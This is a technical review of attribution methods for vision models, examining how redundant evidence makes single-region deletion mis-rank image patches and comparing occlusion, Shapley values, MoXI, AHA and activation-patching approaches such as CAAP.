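The dataset contains a lot of redundancy, though this was not varied on purpose. Its 50 species were drawn at random from the 2,592 possible combinations of 4 beaks, 3 eyes, 4 feet, 9 tails and 6 wings. If a bird loses its tail, there is about an 86% chance that its other four parts still identify its species, compared with about 96% if it loses its eyes. About two-thirds of species should have no part that is necessary for identification. An ideal classifier's confidence in those species would stay the same whichever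 part was missing, so the reference ranking would depend on any small changes left in the logit.

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods, including RISE and LIME but not plain occlusion. All ranked the parts poorly. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the methods can't convey relative importance or that a single score per region is too simple. Redundancy could also contribute, because a method that gives partial credit to duplicated parts would disagree with the reference. BagNet, which adds up evidence from small patches, got the best overall score. Single-part deletion works best for that kind of network.

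FunnyBirds also includes a check that an explanation can pass by marking any set of parts sufficient to identify the species. Hesse and colleagues know these sets for each species, so they compare the parts an explanation marks with the set that matches best. Passing doesn't show that the network used that set.

*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) uses the effect of deleting a single patch as the correct importance score for real photographs. Its training procedure replaces one random patch with the fill in half of the training pictures, so that missing patches are familiar to the model. Occlusion with the same patches and fill would get a perfect score, because it would repeat the measurement used to define the correct scores. If a goldfinch's head and wing are each enough to keep the model's confidence high, deleting either one alone has no effect. Both then have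 zero importance in this reference, and a method that credits them scores lower.

### Duplicating a signal on purpose

To isolate the effect of redundancy, an experimenter has to vary the amount of duplication and keep everything else the same. Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026) did this with time series in *TempShap*. They trained a small recurrent network to forecast a target from eight inputs. Two of the inputs were equally noisy copies of the signal that drove the target, and the other six were noise. They measured the pair's joint value as the rise in squared error when average values replaced both copies, then calculated how much of this value each method assigned to the pair. The table gives means and standard deviations over ten runs.

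| Correlation between the copies | Share credited by leave-one-out | Share credited by the Shapley method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.98 | 50% ± 3 | 104% ± 8 |
| 0.80 | 42% ± 8 | 109% ± 10 |
| 0.20 | 84% ± 32 | 72% ± 47 |

When the copies were nearly identical, leave-one-out gave the pair half of its joint value. With most of the duplication removed, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable. The results in the last row vary too much to rule out a small gap, but ten runs would probably have revealed a gap as large as the 54 points in the first row.

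A simple model shows why the two copies' leave-one-out scores add up to half their joint value. Suppose both copies equal s, their average value is zero, and the forecaster predicts s by taking the mean of the two. Replacing one copy with zero halves the forecast and gives a squared error of s²/4, while replacing both gives s². Each copy's leave-one-out score is therefore a quarter of the joint value, so the two scores add up to half. The Shapley method credits a copy with three-quarters of the joint value when it is restored first and a quarter when it is restored second. Each copy gets half on average, so the two Shapley scores add up to the full joint value.

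For noisy copies with correlation ρ, the best linear forecaster gives a leave-one-out share of 1/(1 + ρ). This formula predicts 51%, 56% and 83% for the three rows, which is close to the measured values in the first and last rows but too high in the middle one. Under this formula, some of the gap remains at a correlation of 0.20.

The figure of one half doesn't carry over to images. In the linear model, losing a copy halves the forecast, so an occlusion test that recorded the forecast would credit both copies in full. They lose credit only because the experiment measures squared error. In the capped-sum classifier, losing one region doesn't lower the output, so each region gets zero credit.

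The experiment also gives a reason not to treat Shapley values as the truth. The results above come from scoring each input at each time step separately. When Zhao and colleagues scored each input's whole history as one unit, exact Shapley values credited the pair with an average of 347% of its joint value. One explanation they suggest is that removing the whole history of one of two matching inputs produces data unlike anything in the training set.

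They also used deletion to compare rankings on three real datasets, with three kinds of forecaster and three training runs of each. When average values replaced the deleted ones, the Shapley ranking beat leave-one-out in 26 of 27 runs. When a statistical model estimated the deleted values from the remaining ones, the Shapley ranking won only 11. Such a model can rebuild a deleted feature from its surviving copy, which reduces the benefit of deleting copies early. The estimates were sometimes poor on one dataset, but without that dataset the Shapley ranking still won only 5 of 18 runs.

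Redundancy may not explain all of the original advantage either. Ranking inputs by the same Shapley values without their signs beat leave-one-out in only 16 of the 27 runs, so much of the benefit came from ranking last the inputs that made the forecasts worse. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their causal evidence for the redundancy mechanism comes only from the artificial data.

### Repeated digits and repeated facts

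Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera (2024), in *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions*, built a close image counterpart. Each picture contains four handwritten digits in a two-by-two grid, and its label is the sum of the distinct digits, so a picture showing 8, 8, 5 and 2 has the label 15. The largest digit appears twice in every test picture.

Suppose a network solves this task perfectly. Hiding one 8 leaves the answer at 15, so each 8 has an occlusion score of zero. Hiding the 5 or the 2 changes the answer. Occlusion would therefore rank both 8s at the bottom, although 8 contributes the most to the sum.

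Sumiyasu and colleagues tested the opposite error. They trained a ResNet-18 and added patches to a blank picture in ranked order. In a picture with two 8s, ranking patches by their individual effects on a blank picture should put both 8s first, even though the second is redundant. MoXI, their method for ranking patches as a group, accounts for this overlap and gave higher accuracy with two or three patches visible. They didn't report where single-patch deletion ranked the duplicate digits, and they had no comparison without duplicates because every test picture contained one.

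Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, studied facts that naturally appear more than once in long documents, such as a value shown in a chart and repeated in a sentence. For questions that a model had answered correctly, they hid either the region annotated as the evidence or every region they had found that stated the fact. As a control, they hid the evidence for facts that appeared in only one place. The first three models in the table read page images, and the last reads text.

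| Model | Questions with a copy | Answers surviving: annotated region hidden | Answers surviving: all known copies hidden | Answers surviving: only location hidden (control) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86.2% | 31.0% | 15.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 76.9% | 30.8% | 20.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8% | 53.1% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-4B (text) | 25 | 76.0% | 20.0% | 11.4% |

Between 41% and 56% of the answers survived the first mask but failed once all the known copies were hidden. A test that hid only the annotated region would have missed that these answers depended on the fact. Because of the control, this is good evidence that duplication was responsible, though the samples are small and a language model did the annotation, with two people independently checking 60 questions. Some answers survived even with every known copy hidden, perhaps because the annotation had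 missed a copy or the model being tested could guess.

Yuan and colleagues don't call the single-region result wrong, since the region is unnecessary. The mistake is to conclude that the answer doesn't depend on the fact. They add that hiding either copy or both can't reveal which one the model read. Their experiment is the closest to a duplication test on real images, but it uses documents and records whether answers survive, without ranking patches.

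### Ranking patches as a group

MoXI builds its ranking one patch at a time. For insertion, it starts with a blank picture and keeps the patch that raises the output most. It then tries each remaining patch together with those already chosen. If S is the chosen set, the next patch b is the one with the largest value of

[f(b) − f(blank)] + I(S, b),

where the interaction is

I(S, b) = f(S and b) − f(S) − f(b) + f(blank).

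In the three-patch example, MoXI can choose A first. B would add 0.85 alone, but its interaction with A is −0.85, so its total is zero. C's total is 0.05, so MoXI chooses it next. For deletion, MoXI starts with the whole picture and rescores the remaining patches after each removal.

Sumiyasu and colleagues tested MoXI on 1,000 ImageNet images that ViT-T, a very small vision transformer, had classified correctly. With only 4% of the patches visible, accuracy was 90% when the patches were chosen by MoXI's order and 25% when they were chosen by sampled Shapley values. Attention rollout and Grad-CAM, which use the network's internals, reached 4% and 2%. Removing 10% of the patches in MoXI's order reduced accuracy to 16%, compared with about 79% for attention rollout and Grad-CAM. The Shapley estimates used 200 samples, so sampling error may partly explain their lower accuracy.

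They also ran MoXI without interactions, ranking patches by their individual effects. Their curves show that full MoXI raised accuracy faster during insertion and lowered it faster during deletion. In their example maps, the single-patch version had to delete patches across much of the image before the classifier failed, while full MoXI deleted a smaller area on the object. Duplicated evidence could produce this pattern, because a patch on the object would score low as long as other patches with the same evidence remained.

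MoXI's greedy deletion search can still fail when evidence is redundant. In the three-patch example, it removes C first, as any method that rescores patches one at a time would.

### Grading a deletion ranking with a deletion curve

MoXI's insertion procedure chooses patches that raise the model's output, and an insertion curve then measures how quickly accuracy rises as those patches are added. The 90% result shows that MoXI finds small sets of patches that are enough for the right answer. It is weak evidence that those patches mattered most in the full image, because the procedure selects patches by nearly the same criterion that the curve measures.

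A ranking method and its test can also miss the same errors. MoXI inserts the three patches in the order A, C, B, which gives the highest possible insertion area, 0.78, even though B ranks last and is interchangeable with A. Single-patch occlusion gives A and B scores of zero, and those zeros would count as correct in a benchmark based on single-patch deletion. A cumulative deletion curve would reveal the second mistake because it eventually hides A and B together. The most informative tests therefore remove combinations of patches that the ranking method didn't use.

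Deletion can also bias the choice of test questions. Yuan and colleagues report that a benchmark built by using masking to locate evidence underrepresents questions whose evidence appears more than once. Such a benchmark contains too few of the cases in which masking fails.

Changing the fill makes a test somewhat more independent. Sumiyasu and colleagues replaced MoXI's masks with heavy noise or fog and found that damaging patches in MoXI's order still reduced accuracy fastest. With adversarial changes (tiny alterations designed to mislead the network), attention rollout did slightly better than MoXI. All of these checks still damage patches cumulatively in ranked order.

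The circularity is more direct for AHA, which Schinagl and colleagues trained to improve the deletion and insertion areas. Their results for each fill show how much these scores depend on the test's settings. The table gives scores for the predicted class on ViT-B/16.

| Method | Deletion, black | Deletion, mean colour | Deletion, blurred | Insertion, black | Insertion, mean colour | Insertion, blurred |
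| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TIS | 0.121 | 0.133 | 0.173 | 0.598 | 0.628 | 0.688 |
| MDA | 0.134 | 0.141 | 0.192 | 0.577 | 0.601 | 0.656 |
| AHA, one pass | 0.120 | 0.133 | 0.162 | 0.569 | 0.599 | 0.666 |
| AHA, three refinement steps | 0.108 | 0.118 | 0.139 | 0.601 | 0.636 | 0.710 |

Changing the fill can matter more than changing the method. Refined AHA has the best deletion area for every fill, but its score with blur is worse than MDA's with black. Anyone comparing scores from two papers with different fills could pick the wrong method. Even when all the methods use the same fill, their ranking can depend on which fill it is. MDA beats one-pass AHA on insertion with black or the mean colour but loses with blur. On ConvNeXt Small, a convolutional network, Grad-CAM beats refined AHA on insertion with black (0.595 to 0.568) and the mean colour (0.661 to 0.624) but loses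 with blur (0.624 to 0.632).

MDA also does better in the setting its developers chose, which uses 5,000 confidently classified pictures, with a black fill for deletion and an adjusted blur for insertion. There, its insertion area exceeds its deletion area by 0.624, compared with 0.565 for TIS. In Schinagl and colleagues' main test, TIS is ahead, 0.496 to 0.456. The two tests use different pictures as well as different fills, so the fills may not be the only reason the ranking changes.

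Refined AHA beat both methods in both settings, but one-pass AHA fell behind TIS in the main test (0.473 to 0.496). One-pass AHA scored best of the four methods tested with ROAD, which blends missing pixels into their surroundings, so AHA's good results don't depend on one way of filling in missing pixels. But ROAD also removes regions in ranked order, so it isn't fully independent of the training objective.

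### Overlap with object outlines

Another way to grade a map is to compare it with an outline of the object, which requires no deletion. Schinagl and colleagues did this for ViT-B/32 by measuring intersection over union, the area shared by the map and the outline divided by the area covered by either. MDA scored 0.702, one-pass AHA 0.667, TIS 0.586 and ViT-CX 0.535. They take AHA's score to confirm that its maps aren't an artefact of training on the curves.

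However, an outline shows where the object is, and the classifier may rely on only part of the object or on the background. On the same network, TIS had a better deletion area than MDA (0.170 against 0.197) and a better insertion area (0.609 against 0.594), despite its much lower overlap. The tests used different pictures, but the disagreement suggests that overlap and deletion scores measure different things. AHA also builds its maps with DINOv3, a separate vision network, which may produce some of the sharp object edges.

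To plant a shortcut, Schinagl and colleagues retrained ViT-B/16 with a small white circle in every training picture of sunglasses. The retrained model correctly classified all sunglasses pictures with the circle. The original AHA explainer, which had not been trained on the circle, highlighted the usual features of sunglasses. After they refined its maps using the retrained classifier, the maps highlighted the circle. If the classifier relied on the circle, the refined map was better even though it would match an outline of the sunglasses less well. But the sunglasses were still visible, so they and the circle may have been redundant evidence.

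An outline also can't show which parts of an object are interchangeable. A goldfinch's outline contains both the head and the wing, so a map that marks both scores well whether the network adds their signals together or ignores the wing while the head is visible. A map that marks only the head would score worse, even if the network ignored the wing and the map were therefore correct.

### How often deletion mis-ranks regions in ordinary photographs

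No one appears to have measured how often single-patch deletion mis-ranks regions in ordinary photographs. The closest figure comes from Shitole and colleagues, who found that 18% of ImageNet images had separate regions that were each sufficient for VGG's classification, but this figure does not count ranking errors.

The document study allows a rough estimate of how often the test fails on documents. Yuan and colleagues found that 19.5% of the questions in one test sample had a copy of a required fact outside the annotated evidence. When a copy was present, hiding one region failed to reveal the answer's dependence on the fact about half the time. If the questions in the masking experiment were typical, the test would miss this dependence for roughly one question in ten. The estimate doesn't apply to photographs, which don't restate their contents as reports do.

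The error rate for photographs would depend on the definition of reliance. If reliance means that a patch is necessary when everything else is visible, redundancy causes no errors, because single-patch deletion measures that necessity. If it means that the prediction depends on a patch jointly with another, researchers could hide every pair and count how often two low-scoring patches have a large combined effect, using pairs of background patches as a control. For 1,000 photographs with 196 patches each, this would take about 19 million forward passes, which is practical for a small classifier. If reliance means use in the original forward pass, deletion tests alone can't measure the error rate, because the capped-sum and head-first classifiers give identical outputs for every combination of hidden regions.

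## Interventions on activations: what pixel deletion can miss

Hiding regions can't distinguish the capped-sum classifier from the head-first one. Changing activations might, because only the head-first rule blocks the wing's signal while the head is visible. In activation patching, an experimenter copies internal activations from one run of a network into another and measures how the output changes. Here, the experimenter saves the wing's signal from the run on the goldfinch picture and copies it into a run on a blank picture.

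| Test of the wing | Capped sum | Head-first rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hide the wing's pixels: fall in output | 0 | 0 |
| Show only the wing's pixels: output | 1 | 1 |
| Copy the wing's signal from before the point where the head can suppress it: output | 1 | 1 |
| Copy the wing's signal from after that point: output | 1 | 0 |

Only the last test distinguishes the classifiers, and it requires knowing where the suppression happens. Nobody has a diagram showing this for a trained image classifier, so researchers copy activations over a range of layers or test one layer after another.

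### Copying a patch into a blank run

Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*, use activation patching to rank the patches of a picture. Their method, CAAP, works like this on a vision transformer:

1. Run the picture and save the activations of every token at every layer.
2. Do the same for a blank picture, which is white by default.
3. Choose a patch and its immediate neighbours, which together make a block of 3 × 3 patches.
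4. In the blank run, replace the block's activations with the ones saved from the picture, from the first layer to about two-thirds of the way through the network (layer 16 of 24 in the large models).
5. Let the class token read this mixture, run the remaining layers and record the confidence in the class. That confidence is the patch's score.
6. Repeat for every patch.

The other patch tokens keep their blank activations throughout, so the copied block can affect the score only through the class token. This also makes the method faster than occlusion, which needs a separate pass for each patch. After one ordinary pass for the picture, the experimenter can give each patch its own class token and compute all the scores in one large forward pass.

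CAAP measures whether a patch's activations are enough to support the label when almost everything else is blank, so it avoids the main problem with single-patch deletion. Restoring each patch's pixels to a blank picture avoids it too, since this ranks A and B first in the three-patch example.

Copying activations should help more when a classifier needs several patches together. If it needs both the red face and the wing bar, either one alone on a blank picture scores zero. But in the full picture, attention may have added information about the face to the wing's token, and copying that token's activations into the blank run copies this information too.

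### Results on four networks

Izadi and colleagues compared CAAP with ten other methods on 500 ImageNet pictures, using four large vision transformers that differ mainly in their training. The table gives deletion and insertion areas as percentages. The combined score is the insertion area minus the deletion area.

| Network | CAAP deletion | CAAP insertion | CAAP combined | Best combined score from another method |
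| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-L/16 | 42.7 | 73.4 | 30.8 | 22.8 (ViT-CX) |
| CLIP-L/14 | 34.4 | 75.9 | 41.5 | 31.0 (Libra IxG+) |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 43.1 | 80.1 | 37.0 | 28.5 (ViT-CX) |
| DeiT3-L/16 | 31.6 | 64.8 | 33.3 | 35.8 (Libra IxG+) |

CAAP had the best combined score on three networks. On DeiT3 it scored below Libra IxG+, a method based on corrected gradients, because its insertion area was almost five points lower. Its deletion area on DeiT3 was the lowest of any method, but only a quarter of a point below Grad-CAM's, well within the margin of error. CAAP also had a lower combined score than RISE, 20.3 against 23.1, on a smaller transformer with a set of unusually hard pictures.

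Most of CAAP's advantage comes from the deletion curve. On CLIP, its deletion area was ten points lower than the next best method's, while its insertion area was practically the same as RISE's. Ranking redundant patches early would produce this pattern. In the three-patch example, moving B ahead of C greatly lowers the deletion area but barely changes the insertion area. Ranking non-redundant patches better could also produce the pattern seen on CLIP.

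Izadi and colleagues also compared the maps with outlines of the objects. The pointing game score is the percentage of maps whose highest-scoring pixel falls inside the outline. The object score, also a percentage, is the area under a precision–recall curve, and it is high if the map ranks the object's pixels above the background.

| Network | CAAP pointing game | Best other method | CAAP object score | Best other method |
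| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-L/16 | 73.4 | 53.1 (ViT-CX) | 63.4 | 56.4 (ViT-CX) |
| CLIP-L/14 | 74.2 | 56.3 (Grad-CAM) | 66.4 | 57.0 (TAM) |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 41.4 | 45.3 (ViT-CX) | 52.8 | 50.1 (Grad-CAM) |
| DeiT3-L/16 | 82.8 | 70.3 (Grad-CAM) | 71.2 | 67.3 (Grad-CAM) |

CAAP's pointing-game results are all multiples of 1/128, so they probably come from 128 images rather than the 500 the paper reports for each dataset. If so, on ViT-L/16, CAAP hit the object in 94 images and ViT-CX in 68, which is still a clear difference. On DINOv2, ViT-CX would lead by only five images.

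As with TIS and MDA, the method that best matched the outlines didn't always have the best deletion and insertion results. On DeiT3, CAAP matched the outlines best but did not have the best combined score.

### Does CAAP do better because of redundancy?

Izadi and colleagues argue that deletion underrates patches that carry the same evidence. This follows logically, since deleting one such patch leaves the same evidence in the others. But none of their experiments varies how much evidence is duplicated, so they don't show that this underrating is why CAAP does better.

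Their main comparison leaves out plain occlusion. An appendix includes it under the name "Input Deletion", which hides the pixels of a 3 × 3 block of patches and leaves the rest of the picture visible. The appendix also tests "Input Insertion", which puts the same block on a blank picture. Together, the two baselines divide the change from occlusion to CAAP into two steps, first from hiding to inserting and then from pixels to activations. These are the combined scores:

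| Network | Hide the block's pixels | Insert the block's pixels | Insert the block's activations (CAAP) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-L/16 | 10.9 | 13.9 | 30.8 |
| CLIP-L/14 | 12.0 | 31.5 | 41.5 |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 20.4 | 29.6 | 37.0 |
| DeiT3-L/16 | 18.8 | 31.2 | 33.3 |

The middle column is the paper's insertion area minus its deletion area. The paper's combined scores for this baseline are lower than these differences. For DeiT3, the printed score is 22.2, but subtraction gives 31.2. The lower score makes CAAP's lead look five times as large as it is.

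On three of the four networks, more than half of the improvement over occlusion comes from inserting pixels instead of hiding them, and inserting pixels requires no access to activations. Redundancy could explain this, since insertion gives full credit to each duplicate. But the scores are confidences, which flatten near one, and transformers tolerate missing patches well. Either of these could also explain it, by making the occlusion scores so small that minor fluctuations determine the ranking.

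The results for convolutional networks also suggest that redundancy doesn't fully explain occlusion's poor rankings. On ResNet-50, hiding pixels gave a combined score of 47.5, inserting them gave 33.5 and CAAP gave 49.2. Across four convolutional networks, CAAP beat occlusion by only 0.2 to 2.2 points, with margins of error of about one point on each score. Judging by Jiang and colleagues' counts, convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 are more likely than transformers to have several self-contained sufficient regions. If redundancy were the main cause of the poor rankings, occlusion should have done at least as badly on ResNet-50 as on the transformers.

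Izadi and colleagues suggest that transformers cope better with unnatural inputs than convolutional networks do. Insertion may do badly on convolutional networks because a small block of pixels on a blank background is very unnatural. To isolate the effect of redundancy, an experimenter could test occlusion and CAAP on pictures like the repeated-digit grids, with the duplicate present in only some of them.

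### Information absorbed from other patches

A high CAAP score shows that the copied tokens can support the label, but the evidence may not have come from the pixels underneath them, because by the middle layers each token has taken in information from other patches.

For example, suppose a sky token absorbs information from the bird's head that raises the "goldfinch" logit by 3. Copying that token into a blank run raises the logit by 3 there too, although the sky's own pixels provide no evidence. Hiding the sky in the original picture doesn't change the logit, because the head is still there. The sky therefore gets a high CAAP score and an occlusion score of zero, just as a redundant wing would, so a gap between the two scores is not enough to identify redundant evidence.

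Izadi and colleagues stop copying at two-thirds of the depth to limit this problem. They measured how strongly patches attended to other patches of the same object and to patches outside it. The difference was largest in the middle layers, then shrank as attention to the background increased. Copying later layers as well made the deletion results worse, which is consistent with background and object information becoming mixed.

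This cut-off does little to separate different parts of one object. Izadi and colleagues treat mixing within an object as an advantage, because it strengthens the evidence for the class. But it is a drawback for someone who wants to know whether the classifier used the goldfinch's head or its wing, since the wing's token may get its score from the head.

Copying each patch together with its neighbours blurs the map further. The blocks around two side-by-side patches share six of their nine tokens, so a patch of sky next to the wing gets direct credit for the wing. Izadi and colleagues tried copying each patch alone, but the maps were worse on every measure they plotted for CLIP.

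To estimate how much of the wing's score comes from elsewhere, an experimenter could cover the wing, save the activations, and then copy the tokens at the wing's position into the blank run as usual. Any score that remains must come from other patches or from the fill. Izadi and colleagues report no such control.

CAAP can also give a high score to an unused backup. In a network that follows the head-first rule, the wing's signal may be intact in the early layers and suppressed only later. CAAP copies activations from the early layers too, so the class token in the blank run could read the wing's signal before it is suppressed. Like pixel insertion, CAAP would then score the wing highly, even though the wing contributed nothing in the original run.

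Interventions on activations also have a version of the fill problem, because combining one block from a photograph with the activations of a blank picture puts the network in a state it would not normally reach. Izadi and colleagues acknowledge this, though they found that the choice of blank (black, white, average colour or noise) made little difference to the deletion and insertion results.

### Replacing a cue one layer at a time

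The reverse experiment starts with the full picture and removes something from its activations. Wang and Lu (2026) did this in *Inference Dynamics* to find out how far through the network the activations at a region's location still determine that region's effect on the prediction. They call the region's content a cue and run each picture alongside a matched version without it. In a separate test for each layer, they replace the activations at the cue's location with those from the matched run, then let the rest of the network continue.

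Let d(u) be the L2 distance between the two runs' activations at position u. For each layer, Wang and Lu calculate

locality = Σ d(u) over the cue's positions / Σ d(u) over all positions,

withdrawability = [z(x) − z(x with the cue's activations replaced at this layer)] / [z(x) − z(x without the cue)],

where z is the logit of the class that the network predicts for the original picture. Locality is a measure of where representation drift occurs. Withdrawability is the fraction of the cue's effect on the logit that the replacement removes.

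For example, suppose a bird's class has a logit of 6 with the original background and 4 with a different one. If replacing the background's activations at an early layer lowers the logit to 4.2, withdrawability is (6 − 4.2)/(6 − 4) = 0.9. If the same replacement at a late layer lowers it only to 5.8, withdrawability is 0.1. The background still affects the prediction, but by the late layer most of its effect comes through activations at other positions.

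#### Birds and cars with misleading backgrounds

Wang and Lu used two collections of composite pictures. One of them, Waterbirds, shows land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The background fits the type of bird in 95% of the training pictures, so a classifier can learn to use the background as a shortcut. The cue is the whole background, and the matched picture shows the same bird on the opposite type of background.

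The task in UrbanCars is to tell urban cars from country cars. The dataset has two shortcuts, the background and a second object, which each match the type of car 95% of the time, independently of each other. Wang and Lu replaced the background in one set of pairs and removed the second object in another. Because the pictures consist of separate layers, Wang and Lu could restore the original background behind the object without inventing a fill.

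They tested a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16 on each collection. They recorded a decline in locality when it fell to half its initial value or less for two consecutive layers, and "lock-in" when withdrawability fell to 0.2 or less for three consecutive layers. The table's depth scale runs from 0 at the first tested layer to 1 at the last.

| Pictures and network | Locality declined before lock-in | Stable lock-in | Median depth of lock-in |
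| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 84.7% | 90.8% | 0.61 |
| Waterbirds, ViT-B/16 | 88.5% | 93.1% | 0.57 |
| UrbanCars, ResNet-50 | 79.6% | 86.2% | 0.66 |
| UrbanCars, ViT-B/16 | 82.9% | 89.4% | 0.62 |

The lock-in percentages cover all the pairs that Wang and Lu kept, while the first column covers only pairs with both a decline in locality and a lock-in.

The order of the two events is weaker evidence than it looks because the thresholds make that order more likely. If locality and withdrawability fell together in a straight line from 1 to 0, locality would reach its threshold of 0.5 well before withdrawability reached its threshold of 0.2, and the study would report that locality declined first.

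Some loss of withdrawability is also built into the transformer. Wang and Lu never replace the class token, and a standard vision transformer computes its logits from that token alone. Replacing patch tokens after the last block therefore can't change the prediction, so withdrawability has to end at zero. But it usually became low much earlier, a little over halfway through the network. ResNet-50 has no class token and gave similar depths, so the class token can't be the only cause.

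Control experiments suggest that the pattern is specific to the cue. Wang and Lu found that neither replacing randomly chosen regions of the same size nor swapping the background for another of the same type reproduced it. Enlarging the replaced area delayed lock-in but didn't prevent it, which suggests that some of the cue's information had moved to nearby positions and some had moved farther away.

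They also trained a module to reconstruct the cue-free activations at a chosen layer. For pairs with a lock-in, the best layer for this correction came before the lock-in in 83.4% to 91.0% of cases. Chance accounts for a good part of that figure, because more than half of the layers typically come before lock-in and ties went to the earlier layer. But accuracy on the worst-performing group of pictures was 6.1 to 8.6 points higher when the correction came before lock-in than when it came after.

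#### What lock-in means for deletion tests

According to the subtitle of *Inference Dynamics*, classifiers keep using removed cues. The experiment removes the cue only from the activations at its own location, at one layer. The cue is still in the picture, and earlier layers have already passed its information on. Removing it from the picture eliminates its effect by definition, because Wang and Lu measure withdrawability against that removal. Lock-in is therefore not evidence that a cue still has influence after its pixels are deleted.

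Activation tests can also miss a region's contribution. An experimenter who replaced the background's activations only in a late layer would see little change in the logit and might conclude that the network had ignored the background. The same could happen with the goldfinch's wing if its information had already reached the class token.

The study doesn't test cases where redundancy keeps the confidence unchanged after a deletion. Wang and Lu kept a cue only if removing it from the picture lowered the predicted class's logit by at least 0.5, which excludes a wing whose removal leaves the logit unchanged. They also couldn't calculate withdrawability for such a wing, because the denominator is the cue's total effect, which would be zero. Some of the cues they kept may have had little effect on confidence, because confidence barely changes when a lead falls from 10 logits to 9.5. The main results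 don't report such cases separately.

An experimenter could use this method to study a redundant wing by hiding the head first. The wing would then affect the logit, and the experimenter could follow that effect through the layers. But hiding the head might change how the network processes the wing, as it does in the head-first classifier, so the result might not apply to the original picture.

### When inserting and removing give different answers

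CAAP and occlusion can disagree about a patch even if neither has made a measurement error. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves a related result for components inside a network, such as attention heads. In his simplified model, component i contributes an amount aᵢ(x) to a score, and the network's decision depends only on whether the total is positive or negative:

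score(x) = b + a₁(x) + a₂(x) + … + aₙ(x),

where b stands for everything else and is the same for both inputs in the example below. Take a donor input with a positive score and a receiver input with a negative one. There are two ways to test component i on the receiver:

- Patching replaces its contribution with the donor's, which changes the score by aᵢ(donor) − aᵢ(receiver).
- Ablation edits the weights to remove its contribution, which changes the score by −aᵢ(receiver).

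Patching depends on the difference between the two inputs, while ablation depends only on the receiver. Khemais proves that neither change limits the size of the other. He then constructs a case where patching any one component reverses the decision but ablating any one does not. With three components, b is 0.5, and each component contributes −0.5 on the receiver and 1 on the donor:

| Change to the receiver | Score | Decision |
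| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −1 | Negative |
| Patch one component | 0.5 + 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 | Positive |
| Ablate one component | 0.5 + 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.5 | Negative |
| Ablate all three | 0.5 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 0.5 | Positive |

Someone who used only patching would conclude that each component controls the decision, while someone who used only single ablations would conclude that none of them matters. Both sets of measurements are correct. Patching the donor's value into any one component is enough to reverse the decision, but when one component is removed, the other two are enough to maintain it.

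Khemais attributes the disagreement to redundancy, but a single component with the same contributions also produces it if b is −0.5. The receiver's score is then −1, and patching raises it to 0.5, while ablation raises it only to −0.5. The contributions in his model are also additive, so each ablation changes the score, and an experimenter who recorded the score as well as the decision would notice the change.

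The capped-sum classifier shows more directly why redundancy should make the tests disagree. Inserting either marking's signal into a blank run has the full effect, while removing either from the full picture has none, so here the tests disagree on the score as well as the decision. For a classifier that needs both markings, inserting either signal alone has no effect, while removing either has the full effect.

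Khemais's exact results depend on the components acting independently. In a real transformer, removing an attention head also changes the input to later parts of the same layer, and he derives a formula for the resulting error. He tested the theory on small transformers trained on artificial tasks. Over 39 ablation settings, the simplified model's predictions tended to be worse where this interaction was larger, with a rank correlation of −0.83. A sharp dividing line separated good predictions from bad ones in the first 14 settings, but not in the other 25. In one of these networks, patching a single site pushed the output beyond the donor's, yet ablating the same site left most answers correct.

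These experiments involve no images or patches. Khemais also applies both of his tests to the same receiver, whereas CAAP adds a patch to a blank run and occlusion removes one from a full picture. A goldfinch's wing can therefore get a high CAAP score and an occlusion score of zero, because its tokens can support the label when almost everything else is blank, and the rest of the picture can support it without the wing. Redundant evidence would produce this pair of scores, but so would an unused backup or a wing token that had absorbed its evidence from the head.
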